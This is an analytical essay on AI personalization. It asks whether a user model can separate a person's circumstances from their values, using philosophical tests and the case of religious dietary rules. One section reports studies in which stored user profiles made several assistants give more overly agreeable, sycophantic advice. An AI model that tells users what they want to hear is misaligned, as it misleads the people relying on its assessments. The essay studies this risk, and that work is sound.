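# Where a user's circumstances end and their values begin in AI personalization

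## What it means to personalize to circumstances or to values

Personalization means adapting an AI assistant's answers to the person using it. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all keep information about their users between conversations and use it when they answer. Some of this information concerns the person's circumstances, such as income, allergies or first language, and some concerns their values, or what they care about. Some designers want an assistant to treat the two kinds differently, so they need a way to distinguish them. The question is whether the distinction already exists in the facts about people or designers have to create one to suit what they are building.

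Published definitions of personalization do not separate circumstances from values, and most consist of a single list. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems*, describes features that adapt to a user's "preferences, behavior, history, or context". *Attn-GS* (2026), a paper on compressing user profiles, refers to "individual user preferences and contexts", and *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) lists profiles, dialogue histories and inferred preferences. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) defines the goal more narrowly as matching one individual's preferences in content and style, so an allergy matters only through the preferences it produces. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, come closest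 to a division. They distinguish adapting to how a user likes answers written, adapting to knowledge about the user, and respecting the user's values. Yet their example of useful knowledge in finance, "a user's risk tolerance and budgetary constraints", combines an attitude with a circumstance.

### What a user model holds

A user model is whatever an assistant stores or infers about a person and uses to shape its answers. The simplest way to build one is to let users enter the information themselves. *It's (Getting) Personal* (Sampson and Bogen, 2025) describes account settings for language, location and date of birth, and free-text boxes where people write what the assistant should take into account.

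An assistant can also carry information over from earlier conversations. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 post about ChatGPT's memory, the company introduced "saved memories" in April 2024. These were short notes that the system wrote during a chat, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip. A year later, OpenAI added a background process that goes through past chats and writes up what may be useful. The 2026 version is based on that process. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, a help page, also lists files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources, and says that the summary users can inspect may omit some of what the system uses.

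The remaining route is inference. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, studied 2,050 saved memories from people who had donated their ChatGPT data. In 96% of cases they found no request from the user to remember anything, but a language model given the user's full history rated 77% of the memories as stated or paraphrased, 14% as logically inferred and 9% as weakly supported or unsupported. One person had asked for bands like Nirvana, and the system stored "User likes Nirvana." Another had asked for cheap meals that would give him more energy. The entry, as quoted in the paper, records that he wants to improve his energy levels through his diet but doesn't mention money.

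Information about a user usually reaches the language model as text. Software selects the entries that seem relevant and places them before the user's request, and the model replies based on the combined text. Kirk and colleagues express personalization as a formula. An ordinary language model gives each next word *w*ₜ a probability that depends on the words before it, p(*w*ₜ | *w*₍<ₜ₎). A personalized model uses p(*w*ₜ | *w*₍<ₜ₎, *U*ᵢ), where the single symbol *U*ᵢ represents the entire user.

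*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of assistants that plan and act, uses a similar notation. The agent chooses an action based on the state of its environment, its own internal state and the user's preferences, *p*ᵤ. It estimates *p*ᵤ partly from demographic attributes, so a low income counts as evidence about what the user prefers.

### Circumstances, tastes, values and preferences

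A circumstance is a fact about the user's situation that changes which options the user has or what those options lead to, whatever the user cares about. For example, someone without a car cannot easily shop at a warehouse outside town, however much they want to.

A value is something the user cares about for its own sake and treats as a reason for acting in many situations. A person who values honesty returns extra change at the till and doesn't pad an expense claim.

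A taste is a preference that the user doesn't justify further and doesn't need to. A typical example is preferring tea to coffee.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another, and it may come from a combination of circumstances, beliefs, tastes and values. Someone may prefer the train to flying because it is cheaper, because they believe it is quicker door to door, because they enjoy looking out of the window, or because they worry about emissions. The ranking is the same in each case. *VIBE-Bench* (Jiang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) uses the word differently. It defines a preference as the set of "constraints and objectives" that should govern one particular request, and calls the standing information about a user the profile. This distinction is useful because a profile alone does not determine what the person wants today.

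A utility function represents a person's preferences by assigning higher numbers to the options they prefer. If Ana would choose curry over soup and soup over salad, her utility function could assign 3 to curry, 2 to soup and 1 to salad. A reward function is the set of scores that a learning system assigns to states or outcomes and tries to maximize. Developers often estimate reward functions from human choices. For example, a recipe app has a crude reward function if it adds a point to a dish every time the user cooks it.

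AI researchers have often treated reward or utility numbers as a stand-in for values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes a dominant approach that equates values with human preferences, which it calls reward or utility. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) disputes that preferences represent values adequately, and *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020) had already argued that talk of utility and value functions can "smuggle in notions about what values are". This is a practical problem for personalization. If Ana cooks lentils four nights a week, a recipe app gives lentils the same high score whether she is short of money, loves lentils, or has given up meat on principle.

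### One request and four entries

Suppose a user types "plan my week of dinners", and the assistant's user model holds four relevant entries.

| Stored entry | Kind | Effect on the plan |
|---|---|---|
| The user has about $60 a week for dinners. | Circumstance | Caps the total, so one expensive dish means cheaper ones on other nights |
| The user is allergic to peanuts. | Circumstance | Removes satay and any sauce that may contain peanut, at any price |
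| The user dislikes coriander. | Taste | Puts parsley in the salsa and keeps the dish |
| The user cares about how farm animals live. | Value | Replaces chicken with beans, or spends more on higher-welfare eggs |

All four change the answer, and they interfere with one another. Higher-welfare eggs use up part of the $60, so the assistant has to decide how much of a small budget to spend on the user's concern for animals.

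The textbook account of choice separates a person's circumstances, *c*, from their utility function, *u*. Circumstances determine the set of available plans *A*(*c*) and the outcome *o*(*x*, *c*) of each plan *x*. The utility function ranks the outcomes, and the best plan is the one in *A*(*c*) that makes *u*(*o*(*x*, *c*)) largest. The budget affects *A* by ruling out plans the user can't afford. The allergy affects *o*, because the user can still buy satay but eating it would put them in hospital. The user's attitudes to coriander and animals are part of *u*. But an assistant receives all this as four short sentences of much the same form, which don't separate *c* from *u*.

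The sentences look alike partly because developers ask for them that way. Mem0, a memory system for language models, uses an instruction, reprinted in *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks* (2026), to extract "facts and preferences" and return them all as lines of text under one heading, "facts". In the version in *ElasticMem* (2026), dietary restrictions come under "Health and Wellness Preferences", which would cover both the peanut allergy and a diet adopted for the sake of animals. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), the instruction is to write one sentence per "fact or trait" and blend in reasonable inferences. OpenAI also mixes the categories in its examples, giving "I'm vegetarian" as an instance of "personal preferences or constraints" and "I live near San Francisco" as an *implicit preference*. OpenAI's *How does "Reference saved memories" work?* lists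 a user's name, favorite color and dietary preferences together.

Constraints can come from a user's circumstances or values, so the term doesn't distinguish between the two. A constraint is a rule that removes options from consideration instead of lowering their score. A planner would sensibly rule out peanuts for the allergic user, to protect them from harm, and meat for the vegetarian, whose diet may express a conviction.

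Some designers sort what their systems store, but not into circumstances and values. The extraction instruction in *MemBubble* (2026) separates durable information from passing moods and one-off tasks, and it counts tastes, occupation, long-term goals and inferred traits all as durable. *QUMem* (2026) describes three types of memory. "The user joined a swimming club" is factual, "the user prefers swimming classes with a supportive environment" is a preference, and "the user tends to choose low-pressure exercise environments" is a transferable insight, meaning a decision principle that might apply elsewhere. These types are based on how the system will use each entry. Either a heart condition or a dislike of competition could explain the third example.

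Sorting entries after the fact is similarly difficult. Dash and colleagues classified their entries by the mental state each one described. Their example of a "belief", a category that includes values, is a user who relies on ChatGPT's advice because of limited access to doctors and "financial constraints". Most of that example describes the user's circumstances.

### Why someone would want the line

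The case for distinguishing circumstances from values starts from the idea that adapting to a person's circumstances is mostly harmless and often necessary. A dinner plan, for example, should account for a user's peanut allergy. Adapting to their values, meaning what they consider right or worthwhile, calls for more care because the assistant may start telling people what they already think. The assistant can still take values into account, for instance by planning dinners that respect a user's concern for farm animals. But if the same user asks whether a new study of pain in fish is any good, the assistant's assessment should not depend on what they hope to hear.

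There is evidence that user models push assistants towards agreement. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real conversations from 38 people and compared the personal advice that five models gave with and without that background. With memory profiles, overly agreeable advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, ran a larger test with synthetic users and 14 models. They counted agreement only when the model endorsed something that called for correction or qualification, so respecting a genuine preference did not count against it. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate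 agreement by about 7 percentage points.

Neither team divided its profiles into circumstances and values, so the totals cannot show which entries cause the harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a rise even when the earlier conversation belonged to a different persona, which suggests that part of the effect has little to do with the user's own convictions. Jain and colleagues also took a measurement that bears more directly on values, asking participants how far explanations of political topics reflected their own views. The explanations leaned further towards those views, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale, only where the model had inferred them correctly. This part covered two models, and political views mix beliefs with values, but the result is what one would expect if knowing a person's values were a separate risk.

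OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, sets the same limit on personalization whether the assistant is adapting to a user's circumstances, such as a budget, or to their values, such as religious beliefs. In both cases, personalization should never override any principle above the "guideline" level.

What a user values is itself a fact about the user. "This user values the welfare of animals" is true or false, the assistant can have good or poor evidence for it, and the assistant can record it without taking any position on animal welfare. The line between circumstances and values, if there is one, therefore separates two kinds of fact about a person rather than facts from values.

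### What a principled boundary would have to do

A principled boundary sorts items by what they are, whatever the purpose. People draw a pragmatic boundary to serve a stated purpose, and it may move when that purpose changes. A boundary between circumstances and values would have to meet three requirements to count as principled.

If the boundary between circumstances and values were more than pragmatic, it would have to sort information the same way for every purpose. OpenAI's memory policy, as Dash and colleagues summarize it, tells the system not to store sensitive information such as religion or health unless the user asks. That rule groups a peanut allergy with a religious faith. This is reasonable for privacy, since disclosing either against someone's wishes could embarrass or endanger them. But a meal planner designed to distinguish bodily needs from convictions would have to separate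 the two. If every purpose needs its own sorting, the boundaries are pragmatic.

An entry would also have to stay on the same side of the boundary when someone rewords it, for instance from "cares about animals" to "feels distressed after eating meat".

Finally, an assistant would have to be able to apply the distinction using what it can observe. *FleetPilot* (2026) notes that a user's history provides observations, not a complete specification of their preferences. Six weeks of grocery orders without meat could equally reflect a small budget, an illness, a religious rule, a dislike of the texture or a concern for animals. The useful clue may come from a conversation about something else, and Jiang and colleagues found that current personalization methods are poor at using such clues and largely follow surface similarity between the request and the history. Their users were synthetic, and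 the researchers had fixed in advance which traits went with which answers. A designer cannot build on a distinction that the assistant has no means of making, though this requirement concerns the distinction's usefulness and not whether the boundary is real.

Entries such as the $60 budget cause little trouble on any of these counts, but four other cases are harder. A religious dietary rule removes dishes from the plan just as an allergy does, but the person follows it out of conviction. Risk tolerance, which financial advisers often record as one score, can combine how much a person could afford to lose with how much they mind losing. A stylistic preference, such as one for short, blunt answers, is not part of the person's situation, and it is doubtful that it is a value either. A stated goal, such as losing ten kilos, may sound like something the person cares about for its own sake when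 they want it only because they believe it will lead to something else.

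## Tests that could separate circumstances from values

To separate circumstances from values, a designer needs a rule that assigns each entry in a user model to one side. Philosophers and psychologists have developed several candidates for other purposes, such as explaining how beliefs differ from desires or deciding whom a government should compensate. Five of them can be turned into questions a designer could ask about an entry. Would new information change it? Does it hold in every situation? Would the person be glad to lose it? Could they have avoided it? Do they think other people should share it?

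### Information

In *Intention* (1957), the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If both lists say butter but the basket contains margarine, the shopper has picked up the wrong item and should change what is in the basket, while the detective has written down the wrong item and should correct his list.

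Later philosophers called this difference "direction of fit". A belief, like the detective's list, should match the world, while a person with a desire wants the world to match it, as the shopper does with the list. In a 1987 paper, Michael Smith restated the idea as a difference in how the two states behave. A belief that something is so tends to disappear when the person sees that it isn't, while a desire for it to be so tends to persist and moves the person to bring it about.

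When this test is applied to a user, an item that turns out not to match the world is a circumstance if the user should correct it, and a value if they should keep it and try to change things. Suppose a user has always avoided peanuts, and a new allergy test shows that she isn't allergic. She should stop saying that she is. If a user who cares how farm animals live learns that the hens that lay her usual eggs never go outdoors, she still cares about hens, so she buys different eggs. The test gives the right answer for both users, as long as it is applied to the user's own attitude and not to the assistant's record of it.

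The test does worse with values that people give up because of what they learn. Nussbaum and Sen (1987), in *Internal Criticism and Indian Rationalist Traditions*, distinguish two ways in which modern technology can undermine a traditional value. In object failure, new machinery may make free, unroutined work hard to find, though people still value it. In value rejection, people may turn against that kind of spontaneity itself. The first is a change in circumstances and the second a change in values, but Nussbaum and Sen accept that new facts can prompt value rejection, and they think a reasoned rejection of this kind deserves respect.

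A weaver might value working whenever the mood takes her, then learn that her irregular hours are wearing out her assistants and eventually stop valuing spontaneity. Her preference for spontaneity looks like a circumstance under the test because new information changed it, but it was a value until she dropped it. A defender of the test could reply that she had a deeper value all along, such as treating people considerately, and that spontaneity conflicted with it. That may be true of her, but if the defender makes the same reply in every case, no example could count against the test.

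Object failure and value rejection are also hard to tell apart from outside, because people often stop wanting what they cannot have. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, quotes Sen's observation that people deprived for a long time often limit their desires to what seems realistic. A user on a small budget who never asks for fresh fruit may have given up on affording it.

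### Generality

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, differ in importance and guide people's choices. Honesty, for example, can matter at work, at home and among strangers, while an attitude usually concerns one object or occasion.

On this approach, an item is a value if it holds across different kinds of situation, and a circumstance if it lapses in some of them. Suppose a user orders takeaway four nights one week and not at all the next, always on late shifts. The pattern comes from the shifts, not from anything the user cares about. If a user is honest with colleagues, relatives and the tax office, the test correctly identifies honesty as a value.

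A peanut allergy, however, also matters in many settings, including restaurants, planes and children's parties, so it would count as a value under this test. All values may apply across settings, but many circumstances do too.

Sen (1967), in *The Nature and Classes of Prescriptive Judgments*, used a stricter standard for judgments about what is good or what people should do. He called a judgment basic for a person if they would accept it in every conceivable factual situation, and non-basic if they would give it up in at least one.

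Sen argued that a judgment can be shown to be non-basic but never shown to be basic. Suppose a user says "I ought to cook at home", and someone asks whether she would still think so if restaurant food were just as cheap and healthy. If she says no, the judgment is non-basic. If she says yes, she might still abandon the judgment in some other situation, and there are endless possible situations to ask about.

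Putnam explains that the essay starts from the theory of R. M. Hare, a moral philosopher who held that value judgments express agreement with commands, and tries to leave room for giving reasons for and against such judgments. The argument serves that purpose because, unless someone can show that a disputed judgment is basic, nobody can rule out that some further fact would bear on the dispute.

A single counterexample shows only that the person would withdraw the judgment as worded. Suppose a user thinks that nobody should ever lie, then admits that she would lie to a violent man who was looking for her friend. Her rule against lying is non-basic, but she may still value honesty for its own sake and regret the lie, even though her friend's safety mattered more. Honesty easily meets Schwartz's standard because it counts as a reason in many situations, while the rule "never lie" fails Sen's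 stricter standard.

The claim that nobody can show a judgment to be basic is too strong when the judgment's wording already excludes the facts that might overturn it. One example is "It is bad for an animal to suffer when nothing whatever is gained by it." A person can see, without checking cases one at a time, that no fact about benefits would overturn this judgment, just as a mathematician can prove something about all even numbers without testing each of them. Sen could answer that her confidence is still a prediction about how she would react to situations she has never imagined, and people do surprise themselves. The argument therefore holds for claims about what a person would go on accepting, but it is weaker for claims about what her judgment, properly understood, commits her to. Judgments worded this carefully are also too general to help much in deciding what to eat for dinner.

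If a person's judgment doesn't change after twenty awkward questions, the designer has good evidence that it is basic, and doesn't need proof. But the entry remains provisional, because one answer could still show that it is not basic. Asking "why?" until the person runs out of reasons, which suits stated goals, has the same limit.

### Endorsement

In *What Is Equality?*, the legal philosopher Dworkin (1981) asked what a society must distribute equally to treat its members as equals. His answer was resources, including people's abilities as well as their money and goods. He therefore had to separate what a person has to work with from what the person wants to do with it. He counted tastes and ambitions as part of the person, and physical and mental powers as part of the person's circumstances.

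Dworkin made an exception for cravings. According to Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Dworkin treats a taste as a handicap if its owner "wishes he did not have" it because it interferes with his plans and brings frustration or pain. Under the resulting test, an item is a circumstance if the person would be glad to lose it, and it belongs with their values if they identify with it.

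The endorsement test works well for a smoker who wants to quit. It counts her craving as a circumstance, because the craving is another obstacle to what she wants. The information test would count it as a value, because she still has the craving after learning about lung cancer and buys more cigarettes when she runs out. A shopping assistant that stored "likes menthol cigarettes" and reordered them every Friday would be acting against her.

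The test works badly for a person's first language. A Portuguese speaker living in Toronto may find English forms slow and tiring, yet be horrified at the idea of losing her Portuguese. Her language is still a circumstance, because it determines which bank letters she can read easily, whatever she cares about. Cohen makes a similar complaint about abilities, saying that his mental powers are, in the ordinary sense of the words, as much a part of what he is as his tastes are.

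He also points out that some people with a strong craving have never considered whether they want it, so they have no wish either to keep it or to lose it. Others have a taste that makes life harder but that they wouldn't give up. For example, someone who loves music that is expensive to hear may regret the ticket prices but not the love of music. So the question should be whether the person would be glad to lose the taste itself, rather than to stop paying for it.

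### Choice

Cohen suspects that endorsement isn't the important feature. In a variation on the case, a wise teacher warned the music lover that the taste would frustrate him, but he cultivated it anyway and now wishes he didn't have it. Cohen thinks even Dworkin would feel less sympathy for him after hearing about the warning. If so, the sympathy depended on his being unable to help having the taste. Cohen concludes that the right line is "between responsibility and bad luck, not between preferences and resources".

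Under his test, an item is a matter of luck if the person could not have avoided it and cannot overcome it now. A designer who adopted the test would count such items as circumstances and everything else as values.

The choice test correctly classifies a peanut allergy as a circumstance, since nobody chooses one, but it often misclassifies a commitment to honesty. A woman whose parents taught her never to lie didn't choose that lesson at five, and she may be unable to shake it off at forty. The test would classify her honesty as a circumstance, although it is clearly a value. The test can also misclassify a circumstance as a value. A man who left a salaried job to write a novel could have avoided his low income, but it still limits what he can spend on food.

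Choice also comes in degrees. Arneson (1989) argues that social and biological factors influence people's preferences, so people are at most partly responsible for them. Cohen accepts that no aspect of anyone's situation is wholly due to genuine choice. He suggests, for example, that the more relevant information a person had when choosing, the less they can complain about the result. A government can reflect these degrees by paying partial compensation, but an assistant that handles values and circumstances differently has to decide which it is dealing with.

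### The dispute over expensive tastes

Dworkin and Cohen both reject the idea that a just society would make everyone equally satisfied, partly because of Dworkin's example of Louis, who has taught himself to need old claret and plovers' eggs to feel as content as other people. Equal satisfaction would require everyone else to pay for the food and wine he needs. Both philosophers would refuse to subsidize Louis, but for different reasons.

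Dworkin's argument has these steps:

1. People should have equal shares of resources. Worse circumstances call for compensation, and more expensive wants do not.
2. A taste that someone endorses is one of their wants. A taste that they wish they didn't have is a handicap, and so part of their circumstances.
3. Louis endorses his taste.
4. Nobody therefore owes Louis anything extra, and the same is true of anyone else who endorses an expensive taste, however they acquired it.

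Cohen's argument begins from a different idea of what equality is for:

1. Equality should stop people from losing out through brute luck, which is bad luck that doesn't result from a risk they could have avoided.
2. Some people endorse an expensive taste that they could not have avoided and cannot now shed.
3. The extra cost of satisfying that taste is brute bad luck.
4. These people therefore have a claim to help. Louis has none, because he chose to develop his taste.

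Cohen illustrates the difference with Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheap, and Paul, who hates fishing and loves photography, which is expensive. *The Resources of Liberal Equality* (Clayton, 2000) explains that Dworkin measures equality by an "envy test", which a distribution passes when nobody would prefer anyone else's bundle of goods to their own. By that test Paul has no complaint, because he could afford to fish as easily as Fred can. Cohen would subsidize Paul's photography, because Paul could not help what he enjoys.

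Another of Cohen's examples is a person who prefers plovers' eggs to hens' eggs because the family ate them at home. Suppose this person, now an adult, also thinks plovers' eggs are one of the good things in life and wouldn't want to lose the taste for them. Dworkin's argument implies that the person should pay for the taste because they endorse it, while Cohen's implies that they have a claim to help because they got it from their upbringing. Dworkin and Cohen can agree on every fact about the eggs, the childhood and the adult's opinion, and still disagree about whether the person has a claim to help.

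Dworkin's reply, as Clayton reports it, distinguishes causal responsibility, which concerns what brought a disadvantage about, from consequential responsibility, which concerns who should bear it. Cohen moves from the first to the second, so that Louis must bear the disadvantage of his taste because he caused it. Dworkin argues that a proper account of consequential responsibility supports looking only at resources. He also doubts that Louis is much different from Paul. According to Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, Dworkin holds that even a deliberately cultivated taste comes from an earlier taste that the person did not cultivate. Louis chose to acquire refined habits because he already liked the idea of refinement, and he never chose to like it. If no taste is really chosen, Cohen would have to compensate everyone, which would return him to equal satisfaction.

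Cohen's position changed in ways that brought endorsement back, eventually as a reason to help, whereas Dworkin had treated it as a reason to refuse. In 1989, a case of religious guilt led Cohen to add the condition that the person must be someone who "would choose not to suffer from" the disadvantage. A lover of Alban Berg's music meets it, because she would keep the taste but gladly lose the expense. In 2004, as Knight reports, Cohen went further and divided tastes into brute ones, such as his own liking for Diet Coke, and judgmental ones, which rest on a belief that the thing is worth having. He now thought that even a chosen judgmental taste could deserve compensation, because asking people to give up something they identify with alienates them from part of themselves.

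Cohen also clarified that people need to be responsible for the expense of a taste, not merely for having it. In Knight's example, Steve taught himself to prefer steak when steak and hamburgers both cost £2. Steak now costs £10, which he couldn't have foreseen, so he chose the taste but not its price. With £10 he can buy one steak and get 10 units of satisfaction, while Harry, who likes hamburgers, can buy five and get 50.

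Knight doubts that we can rely this heavily on the division between brute and judgmental tastes. Someone who deliberately sets out to acquire a taste for Diet Coke must be acting on some value judgment, even a silly one. Even a person who merely takes a sip out of curiosity and likes it acted on the judgment that the drink was worth trying, so it is hard to find a chosen taste that involves no values at all.

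The dispute is about who should bear costs. Dworkin limits his subject to the distribution of resources, setting aside political power and most individual rights. Most personalization doesn't involve deciding who should pay. If Louis asks an assistant to plan his dinners, the money is his own, and the assistant can include as much claret and as many plovers' eggs as he can afford. Whether he chose the taste makes no difference to the plan. A user with $60 a week for dinners has $60 whether the rest went on medical bills or on horses. The choice test is therefore of little use in a user model unless someone else is paying. If two flatmates had $120 a week between them and one wanted wild salmon, the test would matter, because an assistant would have to divide a shared budget and the arguments about Louis and Paul would apply directly.

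What a user likes and what they can afford are separate facts, so "loves opera" and "can't afford opera tickets" should be separate entries. If the user gets a raise, only the second changes. Whether a user endorses a want and where it came from are also separate facts about any want. For the smoker who hopes to quit, endorsement is more useful than origin, because the assistant needs to know whether she wants help satisfying the craving or resisting it.

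### Reach

The remaining test also comes from Hare. Putnam describes Hare as holding that moral judgments are universalizable. Someone who calls murder wrong must agree that it is wrong for anyone to commit murder, or else the judgment isn't a moral one. Hare was describing moral judgments, not everything people care about, so applying the idea to a user model stretches it. Applied this way, an item is a value if the person thinks others should share it whatever their situation, and a circumstance or a taste if the person thinks it concerns only themselves.

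This is the only one of the five tests that easily separates values from tastes. A user who values honesty thinks a colleague who pads his expenses is doing something wrong, while a user who dislikes coriander doesn't think people who enjoy it are making a mistake.

The reach test fails for personal ideals. A woman may organize her life around the violin, turn down better-paid work to practise, and treat music as a reason in many decisions. Music is therefore one of her values, but it would count as only a taste under the reach test because she doesn't think her neighbours should take up the violin.

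A defender of the test might say that the violinist does make a universal judgment, that anyone who loves music as she does should practise as she does. Her commitment to the violin then passes the test, but so does a dislike of coriander, since anyone who finds that it tastes of soap should leave it out. To exclude the coriander and keep the violin, the defender would have to say which facts about a person belong to their situation and which belong to what they care about, which is the distinction the designer hoped the test would provide.

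### Where the tests disagree

The table applies the tests to five items whose classification is not in serious doubt. The allergy, the low income and the native language are circumstances, and the commitment to honesty is a value. The unwanted craving counts as a circumstance, following Dworkin. The generality column uses Schwartz's standard because it is impossible to be certain that any item meets Sen's. The craving fails Schwartz's standard because it comes and goes.

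No row gets the same answer from every test. Reach gives the expected answer in all five rows, but only because the list contains no personal ideal like the violinist's. Counting an item as a value only if it passes both the information test and the endorsement test also gives the expected answer in all five, and it handles the violinist correctly. But it would also count a simple love of lentils as a value, since a person can want lentils, be glad to want them, and have no further reason. The combined test separates circumstances from the things people want and endorse, but it does not separate tastes from values.

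| Item | Information | Generality | Endorsement | Choice | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut allergy | Circumstance | Value | Circumstance | Circumstance | Circumstance |
| Low income | Circumstance | Value | Circumstance | Depends on how it arose | Circumstance |
| Native language | Circumstance | Value | Value | Circumstance | Circumstance |
| Commitment to honesty | Value | Value | Value | Circumstance if upbringing instilled it | Value |
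| Unwanted craving | Value | Circumstance | Circumstance | Depends on how it began | Circumstance |

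## Religious dietary rules

There is a good case for a meal planner to treat "I keep halal" like a peanut allergy and record both as foods never to serve. Halal food is food permitted by Islamic law, which excludes pork, alcohol, and meat from animals slaughtered in the wrong way. When a user with either restriction asks for a week of dinners, the planner should rule out dishes that violate it and choose from the rest. Neither user wants the planner to reconsider the restriction whenever an excluded ingredient is cheap, and neither can undo a mistake after eating.

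An allergy is a fact about how someone's body reacts to a food, but a Muslim user who keeps halal could eat a bacon sandwich without falling ill. She refuses it because she believes God forbids it.

A user's religious dietary rule also has authorities who interpret it, and they disagree. Gelatine, which is used in most marshmallows, often comes from pigs. Some Islamic scholars hold that processing turns it into a different and permitted substance, and others reject this. Some halal certifiers accept meat from animals stunned before slaughter, and others don't. An allergist can tell a patient what her body will tolerate, but to predict whether a Muslim user will eat marshmallows, a meal planner has to find out whose rulings she follows.

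Religious dietary rules have exceptions, unlike a peanut allergy, which is just as dangerous on a journey as at home. Muslims who are ill or travelling may postpone days of the Ramadan fast, and the second chapter of the Quran excuses a person who eats forbidden food out of necessity. Jewish law sets aside its dietary rules to save a life.

A user can question her religious dietary rule or give it up. If she asks for the arguments for and against keeping halal, the assistant should present them fairly. An assistant that treated her rule like an allergy would instead warn her not to eat pork.

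### Constraints and penalties

A designer can write the rule into a planner as a constraint or as a penalty. Suppose the planner gives each dish *x* a score *s*(*x*) for how much the user would enjoy it. With a constraint, it picks the highest-scoring dish that doesn't break the rule. With a penalty, every dish stays on the menu, but a dish that breaks the rule loses points. If *v*(*x*) is 1 for a dish that breaks the rule and 0 for any other dish, the planner picks the dish with the largest value of

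*s*(*x*) − λ*v*(*x*),

where λ (lambda) is the size of the penalty.

The table shows what each planner serves a user who keeps halal and would otherwise enjoy a pork dish. The penalty is 4, so the pork dish's score drops from 9 to 5.

| Situation | Pork dish | Best alternative | Planner with a penalty | Planner with a constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A good permitted dish is available | 9 | 6 | Permitted dish (6 against 5) | Permitted dish |
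| Only a poor permitted dish is available | 9 | 3 | Pork (5 against 3) | Permitted dish |
| There is no other food and the user is starving | 9 | −100 | Pork (5 against −100) | Nothing |

Suppose two meal planners cook for a Muslim user. One subtracts 4 points from the score of any dish her religion forbids, and the other never serves such a dish. On the first evening, their choices are indistinguishable. On the second, the planner with the penalty serves her pork because the lentils are dull, as it would with any forbidden dish that outscores the alternative by more than 4 points. In an emergency, the planner with the strict rule fails her, because it withholds food that her own tradition would allow her to eat.

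Raising the penalty to 10 gives the right answer in all three rows but a wrong one in other cases. Suppose the user is on a long train journey, the buffet has only ham sandwiches, and missing lunch scores −5. A ham sandwich that scores 9 before the penalty ends up at −1, so the planner recommends it, even though missing lunch is only an inconvenience. Writing the exception into the constraint, so that it bans pork unless the user's life is in danger, is simpler than repeatedly adjusting the penalty. Whether the exception applies then depends on the kind of situation she is in, not on how many points she would lose.

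A penalty may still suit some of a believer's dietary practices. Many people who would never eat pork will eat uncertified chicken at a friend's house, where refusing might cause offence. For such a user, the planner could ban pork and penalize uncertified chicken.

AI researchers also use soft constraints, which limit an average. *Learning Soft Constraints from Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (Gaurav, Rezaee and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a limit of three units of energy. A hard constraint applies that limit to every run of a task, while a soft constraint applies it to the average, so some runs may use more if others use less. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines a constraint as hard if its limit is the lowest value that any course of action could achieve, which researchers usually set at zero, and soft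 if the limit is higher. A soft constraint suits someone who wants to limit red meat to about once a week for heart health, but it doesn't suit a halal rule, since a user who ate pork once a month on average would not be keeping halal.

### Inferring a rule from what someone eats

If a user never mentions a rule, an assistant might try to infer one from her meals. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed a method for doing this with recorded behaviour. They assume that people usually, but not always, choose what scores highest. The probability of a course of action ξ is

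*P*(ξ) = *e*^*R*(ξ) / *Z*(*C*)

if the constraints *C* permit it, and zero if they don't. *R*(ξ) is its total score, and *Z*(*C*) is the sum of *e*^*R* over everything that the constraints permit. The method looks for the constraint that makes the recorded behaviour most likely. This is the one that rules out as much as possible of what the person would have been expected to do, without ruling out anything they did.

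Suppose a user chooses each evening between the pork dish, scored 9, and lentils, scored 6, and picks lentils twelve times in a row. If she follows no rule, the formula gives lentils a probability of about 5% each evening, so twelve in a row would be practically impossible. If she never eats pork, the twelve dinners are certain. The method would therefore infer a ban. But a penalty of 10 on pork would make the same twelve dinners 99% likely. If she has no rule but simply dislikes pork and would score it 2, the probability is still about 80%.

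The method can rule out the last explanation only because Scobee and Sastry assume that the scores are known. Gaurav and colleagues make the same assumption, and explain that it is hard to tell from behaviour whether someone is obeying a constraint, maximizing a reward or doing both. Liu and colleagues write that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same behaviour. A meal planner can't treat the scores as known, because how much the user likes pork is one of the things it has to learn.

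A single exception can also hide a rule. Scobee and Sastry point out that their method can learn a constraint only if every recorded action respects it. If a user once ordered a ham sandwich for a colleague, the method could not learn the ban on pork from her order history.

The opposite mistake is to infer a rule that nobody follows. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated travellers crossing a grid of 36 squares. Some preferred grass and others preferred rock, but none could enter water. From 20 unlabelled routes, the method correctly inferred that water was off limits, but it also marked several dry squares as forbidden because nobody had visited them. A meal planner could similarly conclude that a user is forbidden to eat rabbit because they have never ordered it.

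The design of that experiment creates another problem for religious rules. Shah and colleagues treat whatever all the travellers avoid as a constraint and whatever differs between them as a preference. This works for water, which stops everybody. But most users of a recipe app don't keep halal, so comparing users this way would class the rule as a preference, even though it works as a ban for those who follow it. Comparing one user's meals across different occasions would be more promising. If she avoids pork at home, at parties and on holiday, while nearly everything else about her meals changes, a rule explains this better than a string of separate choices.

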